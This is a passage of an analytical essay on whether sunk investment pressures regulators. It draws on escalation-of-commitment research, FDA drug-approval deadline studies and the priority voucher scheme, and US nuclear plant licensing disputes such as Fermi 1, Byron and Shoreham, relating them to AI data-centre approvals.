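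Sunk costs can influence people's decisions even when someone else incurred them. In the plane experiment, a sunk cost raised support by 69 percentage points when the company was the student's own and by 58 points when it was someone else's. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) also reports this interpersonal effect, in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. An official with no personal stake in a developer's billions could therefore still feel reluctant to waste them. These studies don't show whether that reluctance would survive a serious safety objection.

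At least one industry has counted on this reluctance. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who hoped in 1981 to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

A regulator that encourages a company's spending becomes partly responsible for it. Suppose an agency permits construction of a plant and must later decide whether it may operate. The company built the plant in reliance on the first decision, so if the agency now refuses, it may have to explain why it allowed construction. That is easy if the danger was discovered only afterwards. If the danger was already in the original application, refusing means admitting a mistake, which is the situation Staw tried to create. The gas engines for OpenAI's campus in Texas could put a regulator in this position, because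 an earlier permit covered part of what the campus needed.

A minister's public promise can have a similar effect before anyone has spent anything. Arkes and Blumer describe a sales trick called the low-ball, in which a customer agrees to buy a car at a discount and the seller then withdraws the discount. Having agreed once, the customer is more willing to pay the full price. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this from the sunk-cost effect because the customer has not yet spent any money. Similarly, an official who has welcomed a data centre on attractive terms may stand by it after the terms get worse.

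### Changing who decides

If people protect their own earlier decisions, newcomers should find it easier to reverse them. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, tested this with nine years of records from 132 California banks. Banks whose senior executives had left later set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. This evidence is useful because the banks were making real decisions about large sums.

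It isn't proof of self-justification, however, because a new executive gains by declaring the bad loans at once. The losses then count against the predecessor, and later results look better. An incoming minister has the same incentive to cancel a project quickly, but it weakens with every month the minister lets the project run. An official who takes over a permit file may have no such incentive, particularly if the agency's leadership still supports the original decision.

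### Rules and reviews that make stopping easier

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to stop people from spending more on a failing choice. Participants picked one of two products to support, learned that it had done poorly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. They spent less if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. They also spent less if they expected others to judge them on how they reached the decision rather than on its outcome, or if failure was made less threatening to them.

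The finding about accountability now looks doubtful. FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies* records a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who found no effect when they followed the original procedure closely or when they tried a stronger version. The replication concerned accountability, so it does not undermine the result on minimum targets. However, FORRT lists no other replication, so the evidence for targets comes largely from the original experiment.

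A regulator could easily copy the minimum target, for instance by publishing before construction the test results that would lead it to refuse approval. But the laboratory participants did not face the hardest part, since no company lobbied them to lower their targets after the product had failed and no workforce stood to lose its jobs.

People can also plan how they will make a decision without committing to an answer. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) asked participants to plan to think carefully at a critical point. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, this made people less likely to stick to a failing course. Roth and colleagues also point to research in which people cut back once they had exceeded a budget or learned of other uses for the money. An agency could likewise ask how else the site, chips and power connection could be used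 if it refused the project.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied a bank that tried to curb escalation by monitoring borrowers more closely, or moving responsibility for them to someone else, when their risk rating worsened. These measures did reduce escalation, but lending officers became reluctant to record the worse ratings that triggered them. A safety agency that moves a file to a new team whenever an inspector reports a serious danger could make inspectors similarly reluctant to report one, unless someone else can also trigger the transfer.

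## Drug approvals under deadlines and investment pledges

Drug regulators regularly make decisions that could hurt people, which participants in experiments seldom do. Doctors, patients and manufacturers later report problems with the drugs. With enough of these reports, researchers can test whether officials under pressure to approve let through more harmful products.

Drug companies also sink most of their money before they ask for approval. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that a company typically tests thousands of compounds to find one worth trying in people, and that the human trials then last five to ten years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only about 60% of the new drug applications it receives, so a regulator can routinely refuse companies that have already spent heavily. But refusing a drug is easier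 than shutting a finished power plant, because few towns depend on a single drug and the company can often answer the FDA's objections and apply again.

### User fees and review deadlines

In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. Companies complained, and so did patients, especially people with AIDS. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay fees that fund the FDA's drug reviews, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines.

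The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* explains how the bargain works today. Once the FDA accepts an application for review, it sets a goal date ten months away, or six for a drug that treats a serious disease and may improve on existing treatments. The fees pay for more than half of the drug review budget. Every five years, the FDA and the industry negotiate the terms, and Congress then has to renew the arrangement. The next renewal is due by the end of September 2027.

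The fees make the FDA depend on the industry as a whole, which is a reason to worry about regulatory capture. But they don't give it a financial reason to favour a company that has spent more on its drug, since the company owes the application fee whatever the FDA decides. The deadlines don't require approval either, since the FDA can also meet them by refusing a drug.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

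Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of a cautious drug regulator came up earlier, tested the effect of the deadlines in a 2008 paper with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They examined new drugs submitted since January 1993, when the deadlines began. Approvals had bunched in the weeks just before a deadline. The researchers compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with those approved earlier or later.

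| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If 2% of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn (odds of 2 to 98), an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The ends of the confidence interval would correspond to 2.6% and 36%, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in risk to a very large one.

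The intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, which also means that a few disputed cases can change the result. If eight of 100 drugs in one group were withdrawn and two of 100 in another, the odds ratio would be about 4.3. It would fall to 1.5 if a closer look at the dates moved two of the withdrawn drugs from the first group to the second, and two drugs that stayed on the market from the second to the first.

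The dispute that followed was about this kind of counting. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA re-examined the cases and challenged the finding in the same journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors replied. Cohen and colleagues cite the FDA officials' letter as evidence that the original result may not be robust.

In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that these drugs had more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this was because the deadline left less time for deliberation at the end of a review. But in 2017 Schick and colleagues, also from the FDA, studied 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards and approved by the end of 2009. The timing of approval did not predict which 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons or which 30 gained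 a new black-box warning.

It is hard to say who is right, because the FDA has the best records but also an interest in the answer. Even if the association is real, drugs that raise doubts probably take longer to review, so more of them may still be under review as the deadline approaches. Their later problems would then come from the drugs themselves rather than from the deadline.

A drug approved just before its deadline has had a longer review than one approved months ahead of its deadline, and a short review need not be careless. If the deadline does harm, the likely cause is that reviewers hurry to settle the remaining questions at the end.

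### The December surge

Calendar dates provide a cleaner test, because the end of the year has nothing to do with whether a drug is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.64% of these approvals in December, while the other months averaged about 7.4% each. December's share was 15.07% in the United States and 21.06% elsewhere.

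Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year, but not in countries where people don't celebrate those holidays. The researchers think officials want to finish pending work before a break. A formal quota is an unlikely explanation, since the FDA's reporting year ends in September and a quota would cause a rush then.

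Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had significantly more reported adverse effects. In the American records, which are more detailed than the European ones, these drugs were also linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The problem was worse for drugs approved in December after a slow year, when regulators had more catching up to do.

Cohen and colleagues checked whether the drugs approved in December were more dangerous to begin with. The association remained after they controlled for the disease, market size and priority review, and the December drugs were no more chemically novel. American applications also don't surge in February, ten months before December, or in June for priority drugs, as they should if companies were aiming for a lenient December review.

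Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of safety. Doctors miss many cases, and a popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it. The researchers used American data on drug use to adjust for popularity, but they could not randomly assign drugs to December approval. Their rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year suggests only that the harm could be large.

A rushed official could also refuse or ask for more data. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials lean towards approval because the number of new drugs is visible at once, while harm may take years to appear. The FDA mentions its approvals when it asks Congress for money. Companies and patient groups also campaign for approvals much more often than for refusals. An official judging an AI project faces a similar imbalance if a ministry can announce the investment this year but any accident would come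 later.

### The value of speed

Delaying approval also harms patients, some of whom die waiting for a drug that would have helped them. In a 2008 study of the user-fee system, Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of faster approval. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had produced benefits worth $14–31 billion to patients and manufacturers, equivalent to 140,000–310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm was 56,000 life-years, so even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds it by 84,000.

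These figures deserve some caution. The researchers calculated the life-years gained from the economic value of selling drugs sooner, rather than observing them in patients. They based the harm on drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, which leaves out any drug that injured people but stayed on the market with a stronger warning.

Philipson's estimate and the findings of Carpenter and Cohen can all be right. User fees paid for more reviewers, which can speed up a review without making it less careful, while a rush before a deadline can let through mistakes that two more weeks would have caught. Cohen and colleagues accept that looser review could be an improvement if regulators are generally too cautious, but they point out that a sensible regulator would then relax its standard for all drugs, not just those that reach the end of the queue in December. They propose spreading approvals more evenly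 over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval.

### The missing comparison

All these studies measure time pressure, not the effect of sunk investment. As far as we know, makers of drugs approved in late December have not spent more on them than makers of drugs approved in March. The December study supports the narrower point that when officials work under a pressure unrelated to safety, people can be injured as a result. It did not test whether billions of dollars in investment create such a pressure.

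A direct test would compare companies whose survival depends on one drug with companies that have many others to sell. If sunk investment matters, the first group should win approval more often for drugs of the same apparent quality, and those drugs should cause more problems after approval. Company size alone would be a poor measure, because the regulator also tends to know large companies better, and a small company with one drug may have spent less in total but have much more at stake.

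Investment could also put time pressure on the regulator. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 6% interest to build a data centre pays $50 million in interest for every month the building stands idle. It has good reason to demand a quick decision, and officials who give it one may have to skip late questions, as reviewers may have done in the deadline cases Carpenter studied. The drug studies would then be more relevant to AI than they first appear, but researchers would have to show that the company's spending had shortened the review.

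### Approvals that are hard to take back

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can qualify by showing that its drug has an effect, such as shrinking a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

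By then the drug is on sale, doctors prescribe it, and some patients believe it is helping them. The company has built its production and sales force around it. The FDA is back in the position the economic theory describes, like a regulator judging a plant that has already been built.

In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the FDA did not order Makena off the market until April 2023, about four years after the trial result.

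Sunk investment is only part of the explanation. The company had a legal right to a hearing, and some doctors and patients wanted to keep the only drug approved for the purpose. But the company could keep selling Makena during the dispute, so it profited from delay, unlike a company waiting for its first approval. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

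Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a better-known case than Makena but provides weaker evidence. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019, after an early analysis predicted they would fail. It later examined more of the data and reported that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain.

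The FDA granted accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen's share price rose 38% in a day, which suggests how much the decision mattered to the company. FDA officials had worked closely with Biogen on the data and had written a joint briefing document with the company for the advisers. An official who has spent a year helping to rescue an application may find it hard to reject, much as Staw's students kept funding the division they had chosen.

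This evidence does not prove that Biogen's spending or the FDA's own effort decided the approval. Aducanumab was the first new Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and patients' groups campaigned hard for it. Carpenter's theory predicts leniency towards the first drug for a desperate group of patients even if its maker has spent very little.

The FDA never had to take aducanumab away from a large number of patients. The effective check came from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, which had no part in the approval and would have had to pay for the drug. In April 2022 it restricted payment to patients in approved trials. Sales, only $3 million in 2021, stayed low. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, six years before the FDA's deadline for the confirmatory trial, and said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

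### A faster review for companies that invest

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary openly linked drug review to investment by introducing the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which entitles a company to a decision on a particular drug within one or two months of a complete application. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes it as accelerated review "for companies supporting U.S. national interests" and lists five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, developing a breakthrough treatment, meeting a large unmet need, making drugs more affordable, and moving drug development or manufacturing to the United States.

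A company needs to serve only one of the five. In an FDA announcement of the second batch of vouchers, Makary said they went to products whose makers had "agreed to increase affordability, domesticate manufacturing" or address an unmet need. A promise to build a factory could therefore help a company earn a faster review, although the factory has no bearing on whether the drug is safe.

Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?* and the FDA's own account give the steps:

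1. The company sends a proposal of about 350 words, and the FDA meets shortlisted companies in private.
2. The winner submits the manufacturing and labelling parts of its application about 60 days before the fast review starts.
3. FDA scientists review the evidence and write their own recommendation.
4. They discuss it with a review council that includes senior officials, in a meeting modelled on the panels where cancer specialists discuss a patient.
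5. The FDA centre responsible for that kind of product makes the decision, under the same legal standard as for any other drug.

The FDA didn't always follow the first step. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that the agency began awarding vouchers to companies that had not applied, and that it keeps its reasons for each choice internal. According to the consumer group CSPI (2026), the FDA did not set out its selection criteria until January 2026, when it had already chosen 18 of the eventual 22 drugs and approved one. For the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, by contrast, the agency published its requirements before the main trials produced results.

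The FDA originally planned to issue no more than five vouchers in the first year. It gave vouchers to the first nine companies in October 2025. In December it approved the first drug under the scheme, an antibiotic, and praised the boost to domestic antibiotic manufacturing in the title of its announcement.

### What a pledge could buy

Brookings estimated the new voucher's value from the prices paid for an older kind that companies can sell to each other. Buyers had paid an average of $140 million to shorten a review by four months, or $35 million a month. Brookings expected the new voucher to save one or two months compared with a priority review, which would make it worth at most $70 million. The analysis's author considered this far too little to pay for a new factory and warned that companies might repackage projects they had already planned. Makary put the value at more than $100 million.

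The savings were larger in some cases. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that several drugs were approved at least eight months sooner. Eight months would be worth $280 million at Brookings' rate, although the rate probably falls as more months are saved.

Under this scheme the company only promises to invest, and nothing binds it to build once it has its approval. It therefore has much the same bargaining position as SpaceX with its unbuilt campuses. Brookings recommended enforceable contracts that would let the FDA take back the benefit. The scheme favors large companies, since a small one with a better drug may have no factory to offer.

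So far the exchange concerns the speed of review, and a fast review can still end in refusal. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that FDA scientists had delayed two of the voucher drugs. They postponed the review of Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks because of doubts about the trial data and the risk of abuse. They delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of adverse events, including a death. In these two cases, at least, a voucher did not stop reviewers from raising safety concerns.

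Officials with power over a review can use it to hinder approval as well as to push for it, and political leaders may also have been stricter than the reviewers. In *FDA slowdown on Tzield sBLA underlines CNPV questions*, Serebrov (2026) describes reports that Sanofi had asked to take Tzield out of the scheme, and says they renewed questions about whether sceptical leaders were overruling approval decisions.

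### Objections and defence

Critics objected most to mixing politics with scientific judgment. CSPI argues that the FDA has historically weighed a drug's benefits and risks using data on safety and effectiveness, without regard to goals such as domestic manufacturing. According to RAPS's *This Week* (2026), a bulletin of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, FDA staff told the news outlet STAT that the Trump administration was using the scheme as a political tool. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* quotes Congressman Jake Auchincloss, who complained that the agency's political leadership had made the approvals "almost wholly and in an unprecedented manner". His account is hard to reconcile with the FDA's statement that the product centres still decide.

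The timetable worried others. Unnamed officials told the Associated Press that reviewers had heard they could skip critical steps, RAPS reports. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports a different complaint from the health policy professor Holly Fernandez Lynch, who thinks the scheme brought a serious risk of political influence for perhaps little benefit, since many of the drugs might have qualified for other fast reviews.

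The FDA argued in its defence that companies and reviewers waste much of the usual time waiting for each other. Sara Brenner, then the agency's second-in-command, said in PharmTech (2025) that frequent communication would make reviews faster "without cutting any corners on safety or scientific evaluation". This is more believable because companies submit documents early. Brookings expected a review to realistically take 120 to 150 days, counting the 60 days beforehand and likely extensions, and thought the FDA could manage the risk by choosing drugs that were simple to judge.

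BioSpace also describes a voucher that Johnson & Johnson received in December 2025 for a combination of two drugs against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial, so patients had good reason to want it quickly. The FDA approved it in March 2026, and the trial result is enough to explain that decision without a factory pledge.

It will be difficult to tell from the drugs' safety records whether the scheme lowered standards. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by November 2026. In Schick and colleagues' sample, about one drug in twenty was eventually withdrawn for safety reasons, so we would expect 0.6 withdrawals among 12 ordinary drugs. Even if the vouchers had tripled the risk, we would expect fewer than two, and those might take years. Comparing the drugs chosen for their makers' factories with those chosen on medical grounds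 would come closest to testing the effect of investment, but the FDA would first have to publish its reasons for choosing each drug.

### The scheme after Makary

Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. At the agency's public hearing in June, companies suggested improvements and several observers criticised the scheme, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the scheme. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) says that Reuters relied on six sources and internal documents, and that the council of political appointees had become inactive. The health department disputes this and says that the pilot is continuing while the FDA studies the comments from the hearing.

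McGovern counts five approvals since Makary left, and the two most recent did not go through the council. The FDA's career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. This suggests the arrangement depended heavily on one commissioner, as one might expect of a programme that Congress never wrote into law.

Brenner is returning to run the agency as acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). She could revive the scheme she defended in 2025. Congress could also make the scheme permanent or prohibit it when renewing the user fees in 2027.

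## Nuclear plants built before they were judged safe

For decades the United States let companies build nuclear plants before officials had finished judging whether the plants were safe. A plant that is refused permission to operate has little other use, so if sunk investment pushes regulators towards approval anywhere, it should do so with nuclear plants.

Congress created this two-step licensing in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how it worked at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge:

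1. The company described the site, the reactor and its safety features. It did not need a final design.
2. AEC staff and a panel of outside experts reviewed the plan. The commissioners granted a construction permit if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate there without undue risk to the public.
3. The company built the plant and supplied the missing safety data.
4. The commissioners granted an operating licence if they found that the finished plant fully met the safety requirements.

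AEC officials knew the arrangement was open to dispute. But reactor designs were changing quickly, nobody had much experience running them, and the government wanted nuclear power soon. The drawback was that the full safety decision came when the builder had already spent most of its money.

### Humphrey's fear and the "white elephant"

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor called Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The AEC's expert panel was at best noncommittal about its safety, but the AEC granted a construction permit that August without a public hearing. Three labour unions objected. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court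 had to decide whether the AEC should have made a full safety finding before construction.

Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the problem during the debate on the 1954 act. He feared that a company would get a permit easily and invest heavily, and that the AEC would then feel obliged to license the plant. He told the Senate that there would be "considerable pressure, and justifiably so". In calling the pressure justified, Humphrey anticipated the economists' point that approving a finished plant can be the right choice even if permitting its construction was a mistake. He proposed an amendment requiring the AEC to complete its licensing procedures before granting any construction permit, but withdrew it when the bill's manager assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent.

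Industry witnesses complained in 1954 that, under the atomic energy bill, a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. They said this risk, an example of the hold-up problem, would discourage investment. Congress left the bill unchanged, and the industry tried again without success in 1955.

The Supreme Court ruled for the company by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, thought the AEC had good reason to wait for the final design, because engineers might solve existing problems while building the plant. He read Humphrey's amendment as requiring proper hearings, not as setting how certain the AEC had to be about safety.

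Brennan also addressed the unions' fear that the AEC would be unable to ignore an enormous investment. The company and the government both conceded that the AEC was "absolutely denied any authority to consider this investment" when it decided on an operating licence, and the justices would not assume that the AEC would break the law. The company was building at its own risk and might lose its whole investment. Before the company could operate the plant, the expert panel had to report publicly, the unions could demand a hearing, and a court could review the result.

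Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, and not only because of the desire to rescue the investment: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Douglas was describing the stake that the agency itself acquires in the project by granting the first permit.

A ban on considering the investment helps when an agency openly weighs money against safety. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a case summary in a law journal, describes a later ruling that a rule on modifying licensed plants improperly let the regulator consider economic costs. The ban helps much less against the kind of momentum Douglas described, because an official who is too optimistic about a nearly finished project, as Arkes and Blumer's students were, can decide without ever mentioning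 money.

### What happened at Fermi 1

Sunk investment cannot explain the 1956 permit, because the company had not built anything yet. A better explanation, from Walker and Wellock, is that the AEC preferred to leave construction to private companies and needed to show that this policy was producing reactors. The AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and in 1956 Congress came close to ordering it to build six pilot plants itself.

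The money invested in the reactor could have influenced the later decisions. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, a history of the site, the reactor's main cooling system was full of liquid sodium by December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court ruled. The operators achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in August 1963. They then ran tests at very low power until the AEC granted a high-power licence in December 1965. That they spent more than two years on low-power testing suggests the AEC was not rushing to rescue the investment.

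In October 1966 two of the reactor's fuel assemblies partly melted. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, traces the accident to a safety feature. Late in the design, engineers had added metal guides at the bottom of the reactor to spread out molten fuel, and covered them with thin zirconium liners. Two liners came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel.

The operators had received warnings. In June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel assembly was 20–25% hotter than elsewhere, and in August the difference was 40–47%. They suspected faulty sensors, moved four assemblies to check, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The radiation alarms went off the next day, and the operators shut the reactor down. There was no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant.

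These accounts contain no evidence linking the money to the mistake, though the owners may have been impatient to run an expensive plant. Workers at an earlier sodium-cooled reactor in California had also blamed their instruments. A stricter permit in 1956 might not have prevented the accident, because engineers added the faulty part afterwards. Preventing it would have required a better review of late design changes. Fermi 1 restarted almost four years after the accident, and in 1972 the company decided to close it permanently.

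### The refusal at Byron

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, but not its duty to promote nuclear power. A lenient decision by the NRC is therefore harder to blame on the promotional role that shaped the Fermi 1 permit.

In the NRC's best-known refusal, a licensing board (a panel of NRC judges) denied an operating licence on 13 January 1984 to Byron, Commonwealth Edison's two-reactor plant in Illinois. TIME's *Nuclear Fissures* (1984) described the plant as nearly complete, at a cost of $3.4 billion, and the refusal as unprecedented in the NRC's history. NRC inspectors had found in 1982 that some contractors could not show that their own quality inspectors were properly qualified. If those inspectors were incompetent, they might have missed dangerous defects. The board had no confidence in the work of Hatfield Electric,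 which had wired the plant.

Commonwealth Edison was still checking the inspectors' work. The board could have waited for the results, but it refused the licence, partly because the plant was nearly complete and a refusal let the company appeal at once.

In its appeal, Commonwealth Edison (1984) argued from law and evidence, not from the money it had spent. The company pointed out that NRC staff had judged the plant properly built, although the staff wanted to see the results of the checks before recommending a licence.

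On 7 May 1984, the appeal board ruled that the licensing board had been right to withhold the licence while it doubted the inspectors, but wrong to refuse it outright (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, 1984). No one had shown that the plant contained an uncorrected defect that might affect safety, and an outright refusal would be valid only if the company could not cure or overcome its quality-control failings. The appeal board sent the case back to the same judges for more hearings. The five NRC commissioners voted unanimously not to intervene, according to Chilk (1984), in *ALAB-770*.

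The appeal board's final decision, attached to Fitzgerald's *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (1985), describes how the company checked its inspectors' work. The company selected every fifth inspector, plus some chosen by the NRC, and had properly certified inspectors repeat the accessible inspections from each selected inspector's first 90 days. An original inspector passed if the second inspector agreed with at least 95% of routine judgments and 90% of visual judgments about welds. If an inspector failed, the company checked the next 90 days of that inspector's work. After a second failure, it checked everything else the inspector had done and enlarged the sample.

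In the repeat inspections, every inspector from Hatfield and from Hunter, the piping contractor, passed for routine work, but one from each company failed for welds, as did three from a testing laboratory. An NRC official later put the number of repeat inspections at a couple of hundred thousand, according to NRC's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Full Power Operating License for Byron-1* (1985). Engineers evaluated the discrepancies and judged that none mattered to the plant's design or safety. The licensing board authorised the licence on 16 October 1984. The first reactor received a low-power licence that month and a full-power one in February 1985.

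One plausible explanation for the reversal is that the NRC was unwilling to reject a $3.4 billion plant. Its appeal board set a test that few plants could fail permanently, since a company with enough time and money can correct most failings. The engineers who judged the discrepancies worked for Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant, and the contractors' own staff had repeated the inspections.

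In *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*, Cassel and Wright (1984) argued for the opponents that the programme had sampled inspectors without regard to how much their work mattered for safety. A large share of the repeated inspections concerned paperwork, where nobody would expect to find a dangerous defect. The board had also excluded testimony from a reliability engineer who wanted a different kind of check. Even the company's expert on the quality of the work admitted that he could not conclude from the February report alone that the work was adequate.

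The judges may instead have changed their minds because they learned more. In January they had doubts about the inspectors and no final results, but by October they had the results and had heard both sides question witnesses about them. The same judges had refused the licence, so any wish to defend that decision would have made them less willing to reverse it.

The second reading is better supported. The new evidence addressed the board's stated doubt, and we would expect the same decision if the plant had cost very little. But the opponents were right that testing the inspectors tested the plant only indirectly, and an independent firm would have been a more convincing judge of the discrepancies. Byron is still running, but that is weak evidence that it was built well, because serious reactor accidents are rare even at badly built plants.

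### A rule for finished plants

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, is better evidence of pressure. By 1984 it was close to completion, but the NRC was not satisfied with its emergency diesel generators. The owner wanted to begin testing at low power anyway.

In the same 1984 volume of NRC rulings, commissioner Victor Gilinsky objected to a private meeting that the chairman, Nunzio Palladino, had held with senior staff and the head of the licensing judges. Gilinsky believed Palladino had pressed them to speed up the decision and find ways to allow low-power operation. He complained that the staff then tried to "run legal interference for the Company" instead of defending the safety rules. He also noted that the chairman controlled senior staff's annual bonuses, worth thousands of dollars.

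Palladino replied that he had only asked why licensing took so long, as his duty to the public required, and that the staff had raised their legal ideas before the meeting. A federal judge had halted the hearing because its timetable was too tight to be fair. The commissioners then ruled that the backup power requirement applied to low-power operation too. The owner could request an exemption, and its financial hardship could count in favour of granting one, but not in the findings on public safety. The episode is good evidence that the chairman wanted faster decisions, though he could have had reasons other than the owner's investment.

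The next dispute was over evacuation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each plant. Local and state officials in New York refused to take part in planning for Shoreham, and Massachusetts did the same for Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987) reported that teachers near Seabrook also said they would not help in an evacuation.

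In October 1987 the NRC unanimously decided to accept plans written by the plants' owners alone. It explained in NRC (1987) that Congress had not intended a lack of local cooperation to block "substantially completed" plants if the owner's plan gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The Harvard Crimson's *Dukakis Attacks NRC Seabrook Ruling* reported that the change would clear the way for licensing both plants. Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis called the decision a total disregard for the states' duty to protect their citizens.

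This is the clearest sign of investment pressure in the American nuclear cases discussed here, because the NRC gave the plants' completion as part of its reason. In 1961 everyone had agreed that an investment could not affect the safety decision. But the NRC had a serious argument. If a state could block a plant by refusing to plan for emergencies, it could veto a project after the owner had spent billions, which is an extreme form of hold-up. The NRC also reasoned that local officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand.

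A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1988, and Seabrook received its full-power licence in 1990. The following year another court upheld that licence but found that the NRC had not properly explained an earlier low-power licence, according to ELR's *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991).

### Plants that money did not save

Shoreham's owner got its full-power licence in April 1989, but had already agreed with the state to close the plant. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion and had run only in low-power tests, while other expensive plants never ran.

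| Plant | Progress | Who stopped it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, Austria | Finished | Voters, 1978 | Opposition to nuclear power |
| Marble Hill, Indiana | About half built | Its owner, January 1984 | Cost of finishing it |
| Zimmer, Ohio | Nearly finished | Its owners, January 1984 | Poor construction and the cost of correcting it |
| Midland, Michigan | Mostly built | Its owner, July 1984 | Cost, delay and sinking buildings |
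| Shoreham, New York | Finished | The state, by agreement with the owner, 1989 | Local opposition and the dispute over evacuation |
| Calvert Cliffs 3, Maryland | Not started | The NRC, 2013 | Foreign ownership |

Marble Hill's owners followed the economists' advice and ignored what they had spent. TIME reported that the project had already cost $2.5 billion and would cost at least $7.7 billion in total. The owners asked whether the plant was worth another $5.2 billion, almost four times the original estimate for the whole project. Zimmer's owners saved part of their investment by converting the plant to burn coal.

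Safety regulators contributed to some of these closures without refusing a licence. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction at Zimmer because of poor workmanship. Orders like this raised the cost of finishing a plant until the owners, whose money was at stake, decided to abandon it.

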